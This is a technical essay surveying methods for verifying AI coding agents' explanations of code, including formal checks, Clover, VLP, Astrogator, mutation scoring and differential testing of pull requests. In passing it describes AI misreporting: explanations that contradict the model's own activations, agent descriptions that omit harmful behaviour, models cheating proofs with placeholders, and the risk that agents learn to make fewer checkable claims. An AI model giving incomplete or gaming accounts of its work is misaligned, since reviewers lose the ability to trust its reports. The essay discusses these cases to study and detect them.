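The explanations were mostly wrong. Given a selection sort, which puts a list in order, one model correctly tagged the time complexity as `O(n²)`, but its explanation read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the complexity as `O(n)`. In a controlled rerun with GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, the explanations gave the right time complexity in about 18% of cases. Guessing among the three possible answers would have been right about 33% of the time.

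The training data caused part of this failure by pairing each piece of code with an explanation of something else. The 18% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent misdescribes an algorithm. The more useful finding is that the consistency term did not correct the explanations, even when the researchers multiplied its weight by 10,000. The term had nothing left to improve because the classifier was already perfect within the first pass through the data.

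A model's activations can therefore contain the right answer while its explanation gives the wrong one. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest rewarding the text the model produces. A reader who wants to know whether an explanation is true must likewise check that text rather than the activations.

### Checking whether the claims support the conclusion

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, check explanations after an agent has written them. A developer asks a question such as "Can this pointer be null?", and the agent searches the code and answers with its reasons. Sistla and colleagues count the explanation as correct if two implications hold:

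```
CodeSemantics ⇒ AgentClaims
AgentClaims   ⇒ VerificationCondition
```

`CodeSemantics` is what the code does, `AgentClaims` is the agent's explanation in logical form, and `VerificationCondition` is the property in question. The first implication means the agent's claims are true of the code. The second means the claims are enough to establish the property.

Using a formal tool alone to answer the developer's question often requires an elaborate set-up, and such tools tend to be too conservative to give a useful answer. A language model works on the source code as it stands and is good at picking out the relevant parts. Sistla and colleagues therefore let the model do the reasoning and use a tool to check it.

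The tool uses Datalog, a language of facts and rules. One of their examples is a short program that should pass only zeros to the function `output`:

```c
int a = 0;
int d = 2;
output(d);
int c = a;
output(c);
```

Suppose an agent explains that the program is unsafe because `d` is 2 and line 3 passes it to `output`. In a slightly simplified version of the researchers' notation, that becomes two facts and a rule:

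```
defNonZero("d", 2).
outputFn("d", 3).

isUnsafe() :- outputFn(x, l), defNonZero(x, k), k < l.
```

The first fact records that `d` gets a non-zero value on line 2, and the second that line 3 passes `d` to `output`. Under the rule, the program is unsafe if it gives some variable `x` a non-zero value on line `k` and passes `x` to `output` on a later line `l`. The tool finds that `d` fits the rule and derives `isUnsafe`, so the agent's claims support its conclusion.

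The tool never looked at the program. If the agent had claimed that `d` was 0, the tool would have accepted this as a fact and found nothing unsafe. Sistla and colleagues leave checking the first implication for future work and suggest that a code analysis tool such as CodeQL could supply the true facts. Their method as tested shows whether an agent's claims support its conclusion, but not whether the claims are true of the code.

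They also describe an error where this matters, in a loop that continues while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. The program reads `str[i]` before it checks that `i` is within bounds, but in several runs the agent assumed that the bounds check came first and declared the read safe. The conclusion follows from that assumption, so the second implication would hold, but the assumption is false.

### What the reasoning checks caught

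The first experiment used 20 bugs from Google's internal projects. In each bug, a program used a variable before giving it a value. A detection tool had already found the bugs, and the agent had to explain their causes. The agent wrote five explanations for each bug, and people judged 88 of the 100 to be valid.

The checker confirmed only 18 of the 88 valid explanations at first, mostly because the model that translated them into Datalog kept leaving out facts. Translating each explanation five times and combining the facts raised the total to 36. Those 36 included at least one of the five explanations for 13 of the 20 bugs, which is the paper's headline result. The checker didn't confirm any explanation that people had judged invalid, though there were only 12 of those.

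In the second experiment, the agent had to decide whether two versions of a piece of code were equivalent. It was wrong about 8 of 20 pairs, and the checker caught 6 of these mistakes. In one of those 6, the agent assumed that the functions `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` were opposites because C++ programmers usually write them that way. The checker treats functions with different names as different unless something shows otherwise, so it rejected the answer.

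That caution also led the checker to reject three correct answers, including one about a `switch` statement that a programmer had rewritten as `if` and `else`. The checker labeled only 3 of the 20 pairs equivalent, although 8 of them were. A program that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six mistakes but would have rejected six correct answers instead of three.

In this experiment, a second model call reread the relevant code to produce the facts, so the checker was partly comparing the agent's answer with a second reading. This helps explain how the checker could catch false assumptions without verifying the first implication. But it could not have detected an error in the second reading.

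### Clover's comparison of code, text and logic

An older system, called Clover, does compare explanations with the code. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, require three versions of each program: the code, a docstring (a short description in English) and formal annotations. The annotations consist of preconditions, which must hold when the function starts, and postconditions. For a function that returns the largest number `m` in a list `a`, they might be:

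```
requires |a| > 0
ensures forall x :: x in a ==> x <= m
ensures m in a
```

The list must not be empty, no element may exceed `m`, and `m` must be one of the elements. Without the last line, a function that always returned a number larger than every element would satisfy the annotations.

These annotations are in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the first of six checks, Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies the annotations. The other five resemble the round trips in the previous section. GPT-4 rebuilds one version of the program from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. It compares code by running it on five inputs, annotations by using Dafny to prove that they are logically equivalent, and docstrings by prompting GPT-4 to judge whether they describe the same behaviour. A program has to pass all six checks.

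Sun and colleagues wrote 60 small textbook programs and made four incorrect variants of each. In one set of variants, only the docstring was wrong.

| Check | Correct programs that passed | Wrong docstrings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny proves that the code satisfies the annotations | 100% | 0% |
| Rebuild the code from the annotations | 88% | 12% |
| Rebuild the annotations from the docstring | 85% | 95% |
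| Rebuild the docstring from the annotations | 100% | 70% |
| Rebuild the code from the docstring | 82% | 65% |
| Rebuild the docstring from the code | 97% | 95% |

The first two checks don't use the docstring, so the 12% in the second row came from failures to rebuild correct code. The other checks caught most of the wrong docstrings, and no variant passed all six. In a single run, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) and none of the 240 incorrect variants. When each check had ten chances to succeed, it accepted 52 correct programs (87%) and still no incorrect variants. Many of the correct programs it rejected failed because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny.

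The researchers had planted the errors in that test, but Clover also found unplanted errors in Dafny programs that other people had written. It could handle 33 of the 50 programs. It accepted 24 of these, all of them correct, and rejected 9. Six of the rejected programs were wrong, mostly because the docstring contradicted the precondition.

Clover is less reliable at noticing omissions. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 often treated two docstrings as equivalent when one contained less information, as long as they didn't contradict each other. The formal comparison of annotations made up for much of this weakness.

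The approach also needs a docstring that determines a single output for every input. "Returns the largest number in the list" does this, but most pull request descriptions don't. For example, "Retries failed uploads up to three times" leaves out the return value, so a model rebuilding the code might reasonably write a function that returns something else. Clover would then reject the description even though it is true.

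### Generating code with a proof

Clover assumed that models would learn to write both code and formal annotations. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote complete and correct annotations for 28 of the 60 programs on the first try, and for 41 when it had three tries and Dafny's error messages. Later researchers have mostly given models a formal specification instead, and asked them to write the code and a proof that the code meets it.

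*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding. The researchers collected 12,504 specifications and tested models on those that passed their quality checks. A model usually had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean.

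Dafny and Verus find much of a proof automatically, whereas Lean usually needs the steps written out. About 4,000 of the Lean tasks also had no counterpart in the other languages, so the percentages don't measure only how hard each language is.

These figures date from September 2025 and are probably too low for current models. In a related test, which only required the model to verify existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in the previous year. For a short function, writing the proof may soon be easier than the rest of verifying it.

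A successful proof is only as useful as its specification. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, because the original author or the model that translated them had left out a requirement. They also had to screen the models' answers for cheating, such as writing `sorry` in Lean, a placeholder that lets an incomplete proof through with a warning. Software can search for known tricks, but it can't check whether a specification describes what the user wanted.

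### Descriptions translated from the code by fixed rules

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents VLP, a system that generates its own description of Python code, mostly by fixed rules, instead of translating the agent's explanation. VLP builds on literate programming, an older practice in which programmers write a program as an explanation for human readers, with the code placed throughout.

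VLP parses the code into a tree of statements and expressions, then uses rules to turn each kind of statement into a particular kind of English sentence. The sentences preserve the order of steps, the conditions and the values that pass between steps. Some code, such as a call to an unfamiliar library, would still be unreadable after this translation. For that code, a model writes a short phrase for the action, while the rules supply the arguments and the name of the result.

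VLP's description of the upload function might look something like this invented version:

```
Set retries_left = 3
Repeat:
    Try to send path with token and return the result
    If UploadFailed occurs:
        Open "upload.log" for appending as log
        Write path, " failed, token=" and token to log
        If retries_left = 0, raise the same error
        Decrease retries_left by 1
```

The agent's own description left out the token, but this one includes it because the rules translate every statement. The drawback is that a description of a large program would be nearly as long as the program, and few people would read all of it.

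VLP therefore tries to direct the user to the relevant lines. It splits the request and the description into small units, such as an action or a condition, and links corresponding units. A model then checks for seven kinds of mismatch, including missing steps, wrong values and steps the user didn't ask for. For each suspected mismatch, VLP highlights the lines involved and displays a question. The user can accept the suggested fix, keep the line or explain what they want.

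A request to retry failed uploads doesn't mention logging, so VLP would probably consider the logging in the upload function. But the model also has to decide whether an unrequested step is redundant or a reasonable improvement, and it might classify error logging as an improvement. If VLP did ask about the logging, the user would see the line with the token but would still have to recognise the danger.

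Once the user has approved the description, VLP checks the code against any preconditions and postconditions the description contains. For example, a postcondition for a sorting function could be that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input. VLP uses bounded model checking, which explores all possible executions up to a set limit. If VLP finds a violation, it reports an input that causes the violation, but it can miss faults that appear only beyond the limit.

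### How much VLP helped

Yuan and colleagues first examined about 200 bugs from each of two models to see whether a description could reveal them. It could for 82% of one model's bugs and 83% of the other's. Nearly half of the bugs a description could reveal arose because the request left something unspecified and the model filled the gap incorrectly. Most of the bugs a description would miss involved details of Python or its libraries.

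They then tested VLP with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on general programming tasks and on tasks that turned finance papers into code. The share of tasks for which a single program passed every test rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark.

Language models simulated most of the users in these tests. Each simulated user was given the benchmark's correct solution, which specified exactly what the program should do, although it could only answer VLP's questions. Real users often haven't decided how a program should handle every unusual case. In the main human study, only eight people used VLP, each for two tasks. Their success rate fell between the rates the two models achieved with simulated users, which is encouraging, but such a small study leaves a lot of uncertainty.

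The effort of answering questions also varied greatly. With GPT-5.4, VLP asked about 9 questions for each general task and 86 for each finance task. With DeepSeek, it asked about 3 and 12. Many questions were worthwhile, since between 55% and 66% led to a change in the code, but most people would find it tiresome to answer 86 questions about one program.

Yuan and colleagues didn't separately test whether the descriptions were faithful to the code, arguing that fixed rules produce most of them. That argument is fair for loops and conditions but weaker for the phrases that a model writes about library calls, where a wrong verb could mislead the user.

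### Formal queries that read like English

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, start from the request instead of the code. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring servers and other remote machines. It uses a formal query, which has an exact meaning but reads almost like English. For a request to copy all `.war` files from a remote machine to the controller (the machine that runs Ansible), the query is:

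```
copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup
```

The user reads the query and confirms that it matches what they meant, which can expose ambiguities they hadn't noticed. For example, "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying within the remote machine, from the controller to the remote machine, or the other way round. Councilman and colleagues meant the first, but all six models they tried wrote code for the second. A formal query has to name both machines, so the difference is visible before anyone runs the code.

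The queries leave out details that the user may not know. For example, the Python library `numpy` has different package names on different operating systems, so the query is just `install numpy`, and Astrogator looks up the right name in a trusted database. This is practical because Ansible programs mostly deal with a limited range of things, such as files, packages and user accounts. A general-purpose language would need a far larger vocabulary, and Councilman and colleagues expect their approach to work best for specialised languages.

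Their account of correctness shows what a proof can and can't establish here. Let `U` be the set of programs the user would accept and `S(q)` the set of programs that satisfy the query `q`. If the query is a good one:

`U ⊆ S(q)`

The programs a user would accept may be only some of those that satisfy the query. For example, a user who asks to copy a code repository may be happy for the program to install the tool `git` first, or may not want anything installed. The verifier can prove that a program satisfies the query, but only the user knows whether it is acceptable. Astrogator can list the choices in a program that the query left open, so that the user can approve them.

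On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The researchers skipped the extra approval step in this test and accepted any program that satisfied the query. They also left open how to turn the user's request into a query. They suggest that a language model could do it, but the user would still have to check the result.

### Who checks the translation

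All these methods depend at some point on an English statement and a logical one having the same meaning. No tool can prove that they do, because English has no formal meaning for a proof to start from. A wrong translation can lead a tool to reject a true explanation or accept a false one.

This can easily happen with the upload function, which calls `send` up to four times. If a model translates "Retries failed uploads up to three times" as `calls <= 3`, the verifier will reject a true explanation. That mistake is fairly harmless because someone will probably investigate. But if the explanation is "Tries each upload at most three times" and the model translates it as `calls <= 4`, the verifier will approve a false explanation, which will then appear to have been proved.

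Sistla and colleagues respond by translating several times and combining the results. This recovers facts that the model left out, and they expect the formal checks to catch any inconsistencies. But a false fact that is consistent with the others would pass those checks. Getting the facts from a tool such as CodeQL would solve much of this problem, though a model would still have to match the facts to the agent's sentences.

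Clover translates in several directions and compares the results. This protects against mistranslation much better than translating once, because an error has to pass more than one check. But the same model does all the translating, so it could repeat a mistake. If GPT-4 treated "tries" as "retries" every time, the false docstring above might pass.

VLP's reply is the most convincing for explaining existing code. Turning code into restricted English is far more reliable than turning free English into logic, because code has an exact meaning and fixed rules can preserve it. The remaining risk is that the user will misread the result or stop reading.

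Astrogator also relies on users to check its queries by reading them, and people are not good at this kind of task. In the experiment with 86 programmers, participants recognised only about half of the incorrect postconditions. Astrogator's queries should be easier to judge than assertions in Python, because they use familiar words and leave out technical details. But users will only notice an ambiguity if they consider what each word rules out.

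A team could combine these replies, for instance by showing users a description translated by fixed rules and using formal checks for the few properties that matter most. Users would then have less text to judge, and a faulty translation of one property wouldn't hide what the code does.

### A proof about the upload function

Suppose a developer wants to prove the agent's description, "Retries failed uploads up to three times". Let `calls` be the number of times the function has called `send`. The description is true if `calls` never exceeds 4.

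The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start of every pass through the loop:

`calls + retries_left = 3` and `retries_left >= 0`

1. Before the first pass, `calls` is 0 and `retries_left` is 3, so the condition holds.
2. If an upload fails and the function continues, `calls` has gone up by one and `retries_left` has gone down by one. Their sum is still 3.
3. The function raises an error instead of continuing when `retries_left` is 0, so `retries_left` never becomes negative.
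4. At the start of any pass, `calls` is therefore at most 3. The pass adds one call, which makes at most 4.

This covers every possible pattern of failures, not just the ones in a test suite. It also works in the case where the round trip failed, in which a model misread the loop and wrote "Tries each upload three times". If someone correctly translates that sentence as a limit of three calls, the proof fails, and a model checker could report a counterexample in which the first three attempts fail and the function makes a fourth.

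The agent's description is now proved, but the function still leaks the token. `upload.log` doesn't appear in the proof, so every step would still be valid if the function didn't write to that file, or if it posted the token on a public website.

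## What an accurate explanation can leave out

On one view, the description that the proof confirmed is not at fault for the token leak. Readers can trust an explanation once someone has checked each claim in it, and tests and code review should find other problems. On the opposing view, the main danger is behaviour the explanation omits, so checking the claims may make readers more confident without making them much safer.

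The first view is stronger than the upload example suggests. A false claim is a definite error that a tool can find, whereas an omission is an error only if the missing behaviour matters to the reader. Readers can also guard against omissions by asking a precise question, because Sistla and colleagues require an explanation's claims to be enough to establish the property being asked about. In one of their examples, an agent had to decide whether a function could safely read `x[index]`. The agent concluded that the read was safe because the function first checks that `index` is less than the length of the buffer. It overlooked that `index` could be negative and that `x` could be a null pointer. A check that required the explanation to rule out both possibilities would have rejected it.

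But Sistla and colleagues assume that the user supplies the property, and few people reviewing a retry would think to ask whether it records access tokens. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) gives a real case from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. According to its description, a pull request gave the function `differential_entropy` support for a new way of handling arrays. The pull request also changed the function's answer for one list of integers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The developers merged it without noticing this change, and nothing in the description would have warned them.

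### Why checking claims can't find omissions

Suppose an explanation makes the claims `A₁` to `Aₙ`. A claim-by-claim check establishes that:

`Code ⇒ A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ`

Passing the check shows only that the code is one of many programs that fit the explanation's claims. Other programs that fit them may write different files or contact different servers. Removing a claim can never make a passing explanation fail, so an agent trained to pass such checks could learn to make fewer claims.

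### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a perfect tool for listing what any explanation of any program leaves out. If some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has that property.

To see why, suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever writes a token to a file. Given any program `P` that doesn't write tokens, we could build a new program that runs `P` and then writes one. The new program writes the token only if `P` finishes, so the tool could also tell whether `P` finishes. No procedure can do that for every program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work.

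The theorem still allows tools that clear a program only when they can prove that it can't write the token, and otherwise report that it might. These tools raise some false alarms but never wrongly clear a program. Restricted languages are another option, since a program in a language with no file operations can't write to a file. People can also prove things about particular programs, as with the loop invariant for the number of retries.

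For small patches, deciding which unmentioned behaviour matters to the reader is usually a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. Anyone who reads the upload patch can see the call that opens `upload.log`, but the program alone doesn't determine whether that call matters to the reader.

### Changing the code to test the explanation

One way to measure what an explanation leaves out is to change the code deliberately. A tool makes many small alterations, such as replacing `+` with `-`, and a checker tests whether the explanation still fits each altered program, or mutant. If it fits most of them, it doesn't pin down much of the program's behaviour. The score is:

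`completeness = mutants rejected / all mutants`

Researchers have mostly used this method on formal specifications. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A verifier accepted a specification that a language model had written for this function, but it also accepted an empty specification that allowed any result. The model's specification had a mutation score of 0.36 and the empty one 0.09, compared with 0.94 for an exact specification. The empty specification scored above zero only because the verifier failed to analyse a mutant.

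The score comes from *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), which compared it with human judgements of 20 specifications and concluded that it was reliable. That is a small sample, and the score doesn't show what is missing.

Another version of the method changes the program's output instead of its code. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, test whether a specification would accept any answer other than the expected one. The test immediately exposed a flaw in the specification for a function that reports whether a list is a rotation of a sorted list. The specification required every answer of "true" to be right but placed no condition on "false", so a program that always returned "false" would have satisfied it. But when a task has several right answers, changing one into another can make a good specification look faulty,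 as *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out.

In the upload example, mutation shows that the claim `calls <= 4` is weak even as a statement about retries. A more exact claim is that the function calls `send` four times if every attempt fails.

| Change to the upload function | Fits `calls <= 4` | Fits the more exact claim |
|---|---|---|
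| Allow five retries | No | No |
| Allow no retries | Yes | No |
| Delete the logging | Yes | Yes |
| Log the path but not the token | Yes | Yes |
| Post the token on a public website | Yes | Yes |

The last three rows show that neither claim restricts what the function does with the token. A reviewer who saw these rows would know to check how the function uses it. But both claims also fit harmless mutants, such as one that gives the log file another name, and a reviewer could miss the important mutant in a long list of harmless ones.

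### Comparing a specification with a reference

If a trusted specification exists, a checker can compare a new one against it to look for missing requirements. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle in a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks. Each task has an English description, a reference program and a reference specification in the language Lean, and examples of right and wrong behaviour. The model being tested writes its own specification from the English description and the function's signature.

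Let `P` be the reference precondition, `Q` the reference postcondition and `Q'` the model's postcondition, for an input `x` and an output `y`. The comparison has two parts:

```
Q' rejects no correct output:   P(x) and Q(x, y)  ⇒ Q'(x, y)
Q' accepts no wrong output:     P(x) and Q'(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y)
```

The second line tests for omissions. Ye and colleagues call this property soundness and the first property completeness, although in an explanation the second corresponds to completeness. *VeriContest* (2026), a similar benchmark, swaps the two terms for postconditions, so scores under these names need careful reading.

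One task is to remove the element at a given position from a list. The reference postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter, the elements before that position to stay the same, and those after it to move one place to the left. A specification that left out the length requirement would accept `[1, 2, 4]` as the result of removing the 3 from `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. The benchmark includes this wrong answer among its tests, which it uses because the two implications are usually too hard to prove automatically.

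OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original tests, wrote a correct specification for 52.3% of the tasks on its first attempt. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026 (*Eliciting Specifications*, 2026). They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 ask a simulated developer up to three questions about each task, then pass a clearer description to the model that wrote the specification.

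| Model writing the specification | Correct without questions | Correct with up to three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% |

The questions didn't reliably improve the models' scores. Even GPT-5.6's gain of 12 tasks could be due to chance, and allowing ten questions didn't raise any model's score further. The simulated developer had also read the reference specification, which a real developer wouldn't have.

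Systems that test and repair their specifications do better. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) reports 86.6% on the same benchmark, but its tests rely on a trusted program that already does the task. Feng and colleagues report 97.4% semantic accuracy for their own system. They also found defects in roughly 10% of the reference specifications in Verina and a related benchmark, which makes very high scores hard to interpret.

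A good result on one part of a specification can also hide a failure in another. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification whose postcondition passed every test but whose precondition rejected every input the function had to handle. The researchers constructed this example deliberately, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

This kind of comparison is useful for measuring models but much less useful for checking pull requests, because a team that already had a complete specification of a change would hardly need the agent's description. Verina's specifications also cover only how a function's result relates to its inputs, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would mention that a function writes to a log.

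### Comparing the old program with the new one

Every change to existing code comes with a reference of another kind, the previous version of the program. If a description mentions one change, a reader will normally assume that everything else works as before. A tool can test that assumption. Let `D(x)` mean that the description announces a change for input `x`. Then the assumption is:

`for every x: not D(x) ⇒ old(x) = new(x)`

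This means a description implicitly claims that nothing changed except what it mentions, and that claim can be false. In the SciPy example, the description mentioned no change to the function's results for ordinary lists, so a single ordinary list that gives a different result is a counterexample.

Regression verification is an attempt to prove the formula for every input. Rice's theorem means it can't always succeed, but the two versions usually share most of their code, so a tool can often focus on the parts that differ. Differential testing takes less effort, since it only runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. It can find differences, but it can't prove that there are none.

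Researchers have applied differential testing to agents' patches, comparing each patch with a human developer's patch for the same issue instead of with the old code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and found that 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' versions. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), that was 260 of 877 patches, and running all the projects' own tests had not exposed 215 of them. People examined 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

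Pradel's system, Testora, compares the old code with the new and uses the pull request's text to judge the differences:

1. A model reads the change and writes tests for the modified functions.
2. Testora runs each test on both versions and keeps those whose output differs.
3. A model reads the title, description and discussion, and decides whether the developer intended the difference.

Testora could check agents' pull requests in the same way, although it was not designed specifically for them. In trials on four Python projects, it found 19 bugs that developers had unknowingly introduced and 11 that they had unknowingly fixed. It found a difference of any kind in 100 of 525 pull requests.

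The last step was the least reliable. Pradel had labelled 164 differences by hand, 25 of them as unintended. Testora recognised about 15 of those 25 (60%) and raised about 11 false alarms, so 58% of its reports were correct. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so a current model might do better.

Test generation has improved since then. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) exposed a behavioural difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. Developers make most changes to alter some behaviour, so better tests also expose more intended differences to sort through.

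### Whether a log counts as behaviour

For the upload patch, `D(x)` might be "the first attempt fails". When the first attempt succeeds, both versions call `send` once and write nothing to the log, so the formula holds and the patch passes. The leak happens only after a failure, where a change in behavior is already part of the description.

To catch the leak, a tool has to compare each effect separately. Effects include returning a value, raising an error, contacting a server and writing a file. Let `D(x, e)` mean that the description announces a change in effect `e` for input `x`. The stricter formula is:

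`for every x and e: not D(x, e) ⇒ old_e(x) = new_e(x)`

If the server rejects every attempt, the comparison looks like this:

| Effect | Old version | New version | Does the description announce a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to `send` | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Final result | `UploadFailed` | `UploadFailed` | No |
| Lines added to `upload.log` | 0 | 4 | No |

Only the last row breaks the formula. A tool that ignored log files would find nothing wrong, and existing tools might well ignore this log file. Hu and colleagues compare outputs and types of error. Testora compares error traces and whatever a test prints to the console, so it would miss the token unless a test printed the log file. Even then, Testora might not report the token, because it disregards differences that the model classifies as minor, such as a changed warning message.

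Someone therefore has to list the effects that matter. The list can't include every effect, because the new version also takes longer when uploads fail and uses slightly different amounts of memory, and a tool that counted every such difference would flag almost every patch.

### Listing effects mechanically

A team could write one list of effects to check in all its projects, covering files, network connections, credentials, permissions and the other programs that the code starts. Software would find these effects in the old and new versions of the code and reject any pull request whose description omits a new one. It would be safer still for the software to add the new effects to the description, since an agent might describe the logging only with a vague phrase like "improves diagnostics".

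For the upload patch, the software would add one entry, "Writes to `upload.log`". Many reviewers would accept that, because programs often write logs. The entry also needs to name the data, as in "Writes `path` and `token` to `upload.log`", which requires a data-flow check.

Software can find effects by analysing the code or by watching it run. Analysis covers inputs that nobody has tried, but if a program works out a file name while running, the entry may have to be "might write to any file". Effect types can make the list more precise in languages that have them. Watching the program gives exact file names, but only for the situations that the tests create. If no test makes an upload fail, `upload.log` never appears in the list. A team could use both methods and mark the effects it has observed.

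These lists would not have helped with the SciPy change, because it changed the number a function returned without adding a new file or connection. Comparing results is the better check for that kind of change.

### A test that could settle the dispute

The open questions are how often unmentioned behaviour causes harm, and whether tools can find it without too many false alarms.

An experiment could start with real, accurately described pull requests from coding agents. In some of them, researchers would plant one harmful behaviour, such as logging a secret, contacting a new server or returning a wrong result for a rare input. They would leave the descriptions unchanged, and every claim in them would still be true. The other pull requests would contain harmless unmentioned changes, such as an ordinary log message, to measure false alarms. One group of reviewers would get the diff and a description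 with verified claims. Other groups would also get a list of effects, the results of differential tests, or both.

As with AI reviewers, false alarms could outnumber real warnings, because harmful omissions are probably uncommon. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pull requests contain a harmful omission, and a method catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 8% of the rest, roughly the rates for Testora's judge on individual differences. Reviewers would get 6 real warnings and about 79 false ones.

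If the first group caught nearly as many planted behaviours as the others, checking claims alongside ordinary review would be enough for most purposes. If it missed many that the others caught, and the others raised few false alarms, teams would have good reason to require lists of effects or comparisons with the old code. The researchers would also need to audit unaltered pull requests to find out how common harmful omissions are.
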